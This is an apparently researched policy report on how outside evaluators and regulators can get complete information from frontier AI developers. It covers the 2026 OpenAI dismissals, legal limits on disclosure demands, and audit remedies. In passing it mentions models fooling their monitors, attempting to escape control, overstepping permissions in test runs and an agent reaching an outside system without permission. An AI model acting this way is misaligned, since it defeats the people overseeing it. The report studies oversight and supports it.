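OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three employees, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Tomek Korbak worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, cited people who said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that these early reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

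Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, described his dismissal on 8 October in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He also wrote that the company told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

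Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation, wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups, and might not find out why.

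Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that if conduct the company considered normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, every employee has to guess what is allowed. They deny being the source of a press leak. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In the letter, they urge OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also request clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, singles out as an early test of the company's intentions.

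OpenAI replied on 9 October, referring to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the full statement. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It agreed that frontier models must remain open to monitoring, promised to go ahead with embedded evaluators, and declined to discuss individual employment matters further.

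Both sides' accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still give it information he had no permission to share. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for not publishing what it found, as thezvi acknowledges. But Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could have done without making them public. A company that expects a lawsuit may refuse even that, so its silence does not prove that the reasons were a pretext. The public record doesn't show whether the information was a routine technical detail or an important secret.

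Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreements included METR, so OpenAI did not cut it off. Those agreements also contain rules on contact between staff and evaluators, such as Apollo's list of approved employees, which partly meet the letter's request.

The effect on other employees may last longer but is harder to observe. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute. Evaluators can't easily check it because they don't know what employees would otherwise have told them.

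California's frontier AI law would probably not protect an employee who gave information to a private evaluator such as METR, because its protection for safety staff covers only reports to the authorities or inside the company. A dismissed employee could still sue under other laws, but the court would only need to decide whether the company had a lawful reason to dismiss him, not whether METR should have had the information.

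### Whether the demand is lawful

Developers can also argue that a government has no right to the information. The clearest American example concerns California's AB 2013, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Unlike the state's frontier AI law, AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets.

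xAI sued the state's attorney general in federal court at the end of December 2025. It argued that the choice, size and processing of its datasets were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, against the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague for a company to know what to disclose.

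In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show that the law would force it to reveal any. xAI also failed to persuade him that information about training data would be useless to consumers. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. A developer that made the same objection would probably have to explain in some detail which secret a summary of its training data would reveal. It could do so under seal, which would let the judge see the secret without making it public.

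The trade-secret objection is stronger against publication than against a confidential report. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that revealing a company's trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential can be a taking of its property. The Court found no taking where the company submitted its data knowing that the government might disclose it. By that reasoning, a state could require a developer to report its training compute to a few officials in confidence with little risk of losing a trade-secret challenge, since rivals would learn nothing.

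The compelled-speech objection can still apply when disclosures are confidential. American courts give states wide freedom to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company give opinions on a contested subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that the state probably could not make online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the businesses would have sent the assessments to the state only on request. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the same year, it ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

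A developer would have a weak case against a duty to report the number of operations, the number of test runs and the score of each, but a better one against a duty to explain whether its model poses a catastrophic risk, because that requires judgement. The state could reply that a model's hacking ability or help with weapons is a matter of product safety, and that reporting on it, unlike reporting on hate speech, does not require the company to take a position on which lawful speech is harmful. The state's argument seems better, but the two 2024 rulings give developers some support.

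In Europe, companies have relied on the right not to incriminate themselves. *Orkem v Commission* (1989) arose from an investigation into price-fixing by plastics makers, in which the Commission ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company, to answer a list of questions. The Court of Justice struck out some of them. It held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they help prove the case against it, but may not compel answers that would require the company to admit the infringement, because proving that is the Commission's job. Orkem had to answer factual questions about meetings, such as who had attended, but did not have to describe the measures that participants had agreed on to keep prices up.

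The court derived this limit from a general right of defence, so it would presumably apply to the AI Act, although no court has yet said so. Under *Orkem*, the Commission could ask a developer for the date and score of every hacking test it ran on a model, or demand the emails in which staff discussed the results. It could not compel an answer to "Why did you hide the results from us?", because that question assumes a breach. The limit should rarely stop a careful official, because the records usually contain what she needs, but it matters more if the company never wrote anything down.

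Companies also have a right to be heard before the Commission acts against them. Article 94 of the AI Act applies the EU's general rules on product supervision to model providers. These rules require an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to appeal, and normally give it at least ten working days to comment before acting. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards.

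It is less clear when a developer can go to court over a request for information. In competition law, a company can immediately challenge a formal decision ordering it to answer, as Orkem and Meta did, but not a simple request, which it need not answer. The August requests to AI developers were reportedly called simple requests but were binding. A developer might be able to challenge such a request immediately, or it might have to refuse, wait for a fine and contest the fine.

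### Who decides

| Subject of the dispute | Review by agreement | Formal review under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The developer, when it agrees the scope and any extension | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| Completeness | Nobody | The Commission, then the EU courts if it imposes a fine |
| Confidentiality | The developer | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| Publication | The evaluator, except for material that the developer redacts or the contract bars | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
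| Contact with employees | The developer | The company chooses its representative, but staff can contact the AI Office in confidence |
| Lawfulness | Courts, if one side sues over the contract | The EU courts |

The Commission has an interest in any dispute over its own request, but judges can overrule it. Evaluators who work by agreement usually have no one comparable to appeal to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on dispute resolution, and Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is supposed to be independent of the company's managers and will receive the unredacted report, so it is well placed to judge whether a redaction was justified. But it belongs to the organisation under review, and Transluce doesn't say that the committee's view binds OpenAI.

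Delay also favours the developer. If OpenAI took five days to refuse a request, its executives took another five to confirm the refusal and the committee took a week to decide, Transluce would wait 17 days, or about 40% of its six-week pilot, before seeing the material. A developer could lose the dispute and still leave the reviewer too little time to use the documents properly.

Government testers who rely on consent also have little recourse when a developer refuses. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would end up with sole control of such reviews. The institute had no legal right to the model and so could not sue for access, whereas the Protect Democracy Project could at least sue for the White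 House's testing framework.

A private evaluator could sue a developer for breach of contract. But if the contract lets the developer decide what is confidential, a judge would probably uphold most of the developer's decisions, and the case would last far longer than the review.

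## Rules and practices that make disclosure more complete

More information is lost when a company leaves out something no outsider has heard of than when a reviewer and a developer argue over a document they both know exists. Many of the remedies that reviewers and researchers propose are therefore meant to make omissions visible, and only some force a company to hand anything over. Few have a track record in AI, but medicine has tried several of them, and researchers have measured the results.

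### A list that applies to every review

Using the same list of required items in every review makes it easy to see what a developer has left out, which could otherwise go unnoticed.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should report about the models they use internally. The list includes how long the models work without a person steering them, what proportion of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies details like these.

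Medical journals have used a similar checklist, CONSORT, for reports of randomised trials since 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review found that trials in journals endorsing CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five differences were statistically significant. This is modest evidence that the checklist helps, because journals that adopt one may also be more careful in general.

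Some items on a disclosure list, such as the share of computing power that goes to internal models, could reveal a company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only a high-level summary of these items and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. A more serious objection is that lists become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Charnock and colleagues concede that two tests of AI research ability on their own list may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. A short core list therefore works better if reviewers can still ask other questions.

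### Registering tests in advance

A fixed list of details to report improves what a developer discloses about each test, but it does not reveal tests the developer never mentions. A developer can run a test five times and publish only the lowest score without stating anything false.

Drug companies used to do much the same. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

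Starting in 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new clinical trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required most drug and device trials to be registered in a public database, and required results for trials of approved products to be posted there, usually within a year of completion.

Zou and colleagues (2018) studied 142 trials behind the approval of 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs. The share of trials that were registered rose from 64% before the law to 100% after it, and the share with results in the database rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, positive trials were about 1.5 times as likely as the others to be published in a journal, and that difference disappeared afterward.

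Registration may also have changed what researchers found. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Advance registration was strongly associated with this drop, probably because researchers could no longer choose the most favorable outcome after the trial. Better standard treatment may account for part of the drop by making new drugs look less useful.

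Disclosure was still incomplete under these rules. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials, or 31%, published different main outcomes from the ones they had registered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, which left 1,523 trials with no results in the database. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any. The perfect record that Zou and colleagues found was for trials that companies had to show the FDA anyway to get a drug approved.

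Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would record each planned test before running it, including the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the score that would trigger extra safeguards. It would file the entry confidentially, because a public entry could reveal the test questions. Afterwards it would report every run or explain what happened to any it left out. Developers test unfinished models constantly, so registering every quick check would produce too many entries. A rule limited to tests that support a release decision would be manageable, and the testing software could create most entries automatically.

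Such a rule could discourage testing, as in the numerical example of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, unless the law also requires the tests. Enforcement is also harder than in medicine, because an engineer can run an unregistered hacking test alone in an afternoon. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, and any of them can reveal that it took place.

### What the company held back

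Redaction rules such as California's apply to text that a company removes from a document, so they do not help when the company never included the evidence.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the section making this argument, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

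Disclosure would be more complete if developers logged the material they withhold. American courts already require a similar log when a party to a lawsuit withholds documents as confidential legal advice. The party has to describe each document well enough for its opponent to judge the claim. These logs can be expensive, and lawyers often fill them with descriptions too vague to use. An AI developer could group its entries, for example "14 internal tests of research ability, withheld as trade secrets". Competitors might still learn something from a grouped entry, so the reviewer could receive the full log and the public only the totals.

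The company should also have to choose its reasons for redactions from a short list. In October 2026 Anthropic said it could require METR to make only narrowly defined redactions under its new arrangement for embedded evaluators, and METR could dispute them publicly without revealing what they covered. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

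METR's review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research began earlier and ran under looser terms. METR studied internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

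This time, however, METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. After its October review at OpenAI, METR could not say even that much. The table showed readers where evidence was missing, but they still could not judge that evidence. For instance, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

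Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument against publication, but it doesn't apply to a second evaluator bound to secrecy, who could read the same evidence and say whether METR had interpreted it reasonably.

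A reviewer can sometimes correct a public document without revealing secrets. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This tells readers the direction of the error without disclosing the true figure.

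### Signatures, samples and other people's records

When a company answers through its lawyers, it is often unclear whether any individual has checked that the answer is complete. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of an American public company have had to personally certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A named officer of an AI company could similarly certify, after a documented search, that a list includes every run of certain tests, and face a penalty if it does not.

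Requiring an officer to certify that the list of disclosed material is complete would take little work beyond searching for the material. It is hard to measure how much certification improved financial reports, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required it, also introduced several other reforms. The officer also depends on what staff report, and could honestly sign an incomplete list. Certification would be most useful for discouraging deliberate omissions, because nobody could later claim that each department had thought another was responsible.

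A reviewer can check the signed list by sampling raw records. The EU's Code of Practice provides for five random transcripts from each relevant evaluation. But if a model oversteps its permissions in one run out of 10, a reviewer needs 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it does so in one run out of 100, the reviewer needs 299. The reviewer should choose the transcripts, because a company that draws its own sample can discard an unfavorable one and draw another.

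Reading the transcripts may be the main burden. If each were a million tokens long, one person would need about 36 working weeks to read 29 of them. Reviewers will have to give most of the reading to AI systems, which may accept what they read as uncritically as the one that summarised the July logs. Reviewers also cannot sample a run that is missing from the list.

To find what a developer left out, reviewers need a source the developer does not control. Turner used the FDA's files this way, and the Hugging Face investigators used the agents' message board. Cloud companies' records can show the most compute a training run could have used, and that a cluster was busy on days when the developer reported no tests. However, these companies owe their customers confidentiality, so a reviewer would normally need a legal power or the developer's consent to see the records. The cloud companies may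 not be neutral either. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it.

### Keeping records and reading them safely

When fraud at the energy company Enron came to light in 2001, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded audit documents. An AI company could lose evidence more easily, because many systems delete old logs automatically.

A duty to preserve records would require a company to stop deleting them as soon as a defined event occurred, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission. If the 1,300 transcripts from the July attack averaged five million tokens, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a phone. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, saving every layer's activations for the same transcripts would take about 8.5 petabytes, over 300,000 times as much. A company doesn't need to save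 the activations, because anyone with the weights and the text can recompute them. The duty should therefore cover the exact version of the model as well as its logs.

Keeping a model that has just attacked another company is risky, and transcripts can contain customers' personal data that companies should not keep indefinitely under privacy law. Encrypting both and setting a fixed end date for keeping them, which a regulator could extend, would address most of these concerns.

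Secure rooms address the fear that reviewers will copy sensitive files. Reviewers read the files on the company's premises or devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, or in a virtual room like the one the EU court ordered for Facebook's documents. Developers have accepted these arrangements, which is good evidence that they are practical. But reviewers work more slowly without their own tools, and the company may be able to see which files they open. For material too sensitive even for a secure room, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to trust the summary.

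### Employees and outside researchers

Reviewers who work from documents may never learn which ones to request, but employees can tell them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors.

Reuters reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. For these interviews to work, the law would have to protect what employees tell approved evaluators, as well as what they report to the authorities, and companies could not be allowed to demand to know who said what. Companies can reasonably object that an employee might reveal training secrets unrelated to safety. A rule could address this by protecting only information that is relevant to the evaluator's questions and given to someone already bound by confidentiality. After the dismissals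 at OpenAI, staff may doubt that any rule will protect them, and it could take a court ruling in an employee's favour to persuade them.

Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that reveals dangerous flaws, so researchers who do it without a contract could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal for two voluntary promises by companies. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and under a "technical safe harbor", it would not close their accounts. Researchers are hard to tell from attackers, since both try to make the model misbehave. The proposal would give impartial outsiders a role in reviewing applications and account suspensions.

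### Someone else to decide

In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, a dispute could take up 40% of the review period before the company's own committee settled it. If a neutral party had to settle disputes by a deadline, the company would no longer benefit from delay.

Builders and their clients in Britain used to fight over payments for years, and subcontractors went bankrupt while they waited. Since 1998, either side has been able to refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must obey the decision unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it.

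An AI company and an evaluator could write a faster version into their contract, with an adjudicator both had approved in advance and, say, five working days for a decision. If the company missed its own deadline, the reviewer would get access. Disclosure is harder to reverse than a payment, because a client who wins in court can recover the money but a reviewer can't unlearn a training method. An adjudicator could deal with that by reading the disputed document herself, or by letting one member of the review team read it in a secure room while the argument continued. She would have to understand AI training and have no ties to either party, and few people meet both requirements.

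### Who pays, and who knows whom

The last source of incomplete reports is the reviewer. One who depends on a developer for income may not press for a missing file.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Enron as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie's better precedent is the boiler inspection association that more than 20 businessmen founded after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies.

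An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had some auditors assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered.

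A levy on AI developers could fund a similar pool, but it would need legislation or an unusually durable agreement between rivals. Evaluators have begun with their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, released AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Among other things, the developer may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

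The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further, with five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports, do no other significant business with frontier companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may publish their disagreements.
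- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The redaction process has a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding continues even if the findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, apart from some customer and third-party data, and can talk to employees one to one.

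Anthropic's lowest tier does not meet the condition on editorial control. Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from it, but others are academics with less at stake.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are not independent. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund and the evaluators those charities support. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the work on AI risk. Staff move between all these organisations. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the companies' inspectors.

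Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether evaluators also work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they did so last year or have a job offer. One of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was in talks about a job there, yet the checklist answer was "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed them. The standard also does not expressly bar an evaluator that a competitor controls. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, although nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

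AEF-1 could easily close some of these gaps, for example by asking about competing interests over the previous 48 months, as the journal *PNAS* does. The donors are a harder problem, because excluding everyone who has worked with a developer or taken money from the charities would leave hardly any evaluators who understand frontier models. METR's findings on Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence that evaluators with such ties can still be critical. They are not conclusive, since a finding that AI is advancing fast may suit both donors who worry about AI and a company about to sell shares.

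Evaluators paid from a neutral pool would still need the company's permission to access its next model. Only a legal right of access would remove that need, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address it.

### Four levels of assurance

The same favourable conclusion can rest on three weeks of queries or on years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how thorough a review was. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

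| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, some documents, written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
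| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access, including weights and safety-related messages | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

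At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a developer that had published the worst of five runs. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. In "portfolio blindness", for example, the auditor checks a well-behaved public model and misses a riskier internal one. An audit of OpenAI's released models in early July would have missed such a model. The 2026 pilots are hard to place on the scale. Apollo's four months and access to training records resemble AAL-2, but an assessment limited to agreed claims and models is closer to AAL-1 in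 scope.

The cost estimates may already be too low. The free model access OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators was by itself worth about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more fundamental doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. The assurance levels measure how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor, not whether anyone, including the company, understands the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research makes a related point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), where he says that test results may be weak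 evidence of how a model behaves outside the test.

Cotra's worry is a reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other researchers can debate what it means. It is a weaker reason to delay audits, because auditors can already check whether a test took place and what the score was.

### One request, written twice

Suppose an official at the European Commission suspects that an imaginary company has understated the hacking ability of its model, Alder 3. A hurried request might read:

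> Please describe the main cybersecurity evaluations you carried out on Alder 3 and their results. Please also explain whether you consider this testing adequate.

The company could answer truthfully in a page. "Main" lets it choose the tests, and "Alder 3" may cover only the released version. "Adequate" invites an opinion that nobody can check. A better request would read:

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the records it needs to assess whether a developer evaluated a model's cybersecurity risks as the Act requires. For a model called Alder 3, the request could cover every run, finished or not, of any test of hacking ability between 1 March and 30 September 2026 on Alder 3 or any earlier or internal version of it. The developer would give each run's number, date, model version, tasks, attempts, tools, token limit, active safeguards and score. For each run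 missing from its Model Report, it would send any document in which staff recorded why, or state that none exists. It would keep the transcripts of all listed runs. Within five working days of receiving the list, the Commission would choose 60 run numbers at random and ask for those transcripts in full, which its staff could read in a secure room. The developer would also send the job logs for the clusters that carried out the runs, its cloud providers' usage records for the same dates, and a list of every request from outside evaluators for access to these versions, with its reply and the version each evaluator received. If it withheld anything as privileged legal advice, it would list each document with its date, author and subject. The Commission would ask a board member to confirm that, after a documented search, the answer is complete. The developer would have 20 working days to respond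 and, under Article 101, would risk a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Sixty random transcripts give a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that happens in 5% of runs. Requesting documents about discarded runs instead of an explanation complies with the *Orkem* judgment, because the company has to hand over existing records, not confess to anything. The dates and subject tie each demand to a suspected breach, as the court required in the Meta case.

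Parts of the text go beyond what the Commission can clearly require. Article 91 requires an authorised representative to answer but does not let the Commission demand a board member, so the line asking for one is only a request. It is also unclear whether the Commission could punish a company for deleting transcripts it had been told to keep but not yet to send.

The company will probably object to the work involved, but software that runs thousands of tests normally records them, and an engineer could export most of the list. The easiest way to avoid full disclosure would be to call some hacking tests "training exercises" and leave them off. The computing records are there to catch such omissions. If the clusters ran 5,200 jobs on Alder 3 and the list accounts for only 4,900, the official can ask about the other 300 in her next letter.
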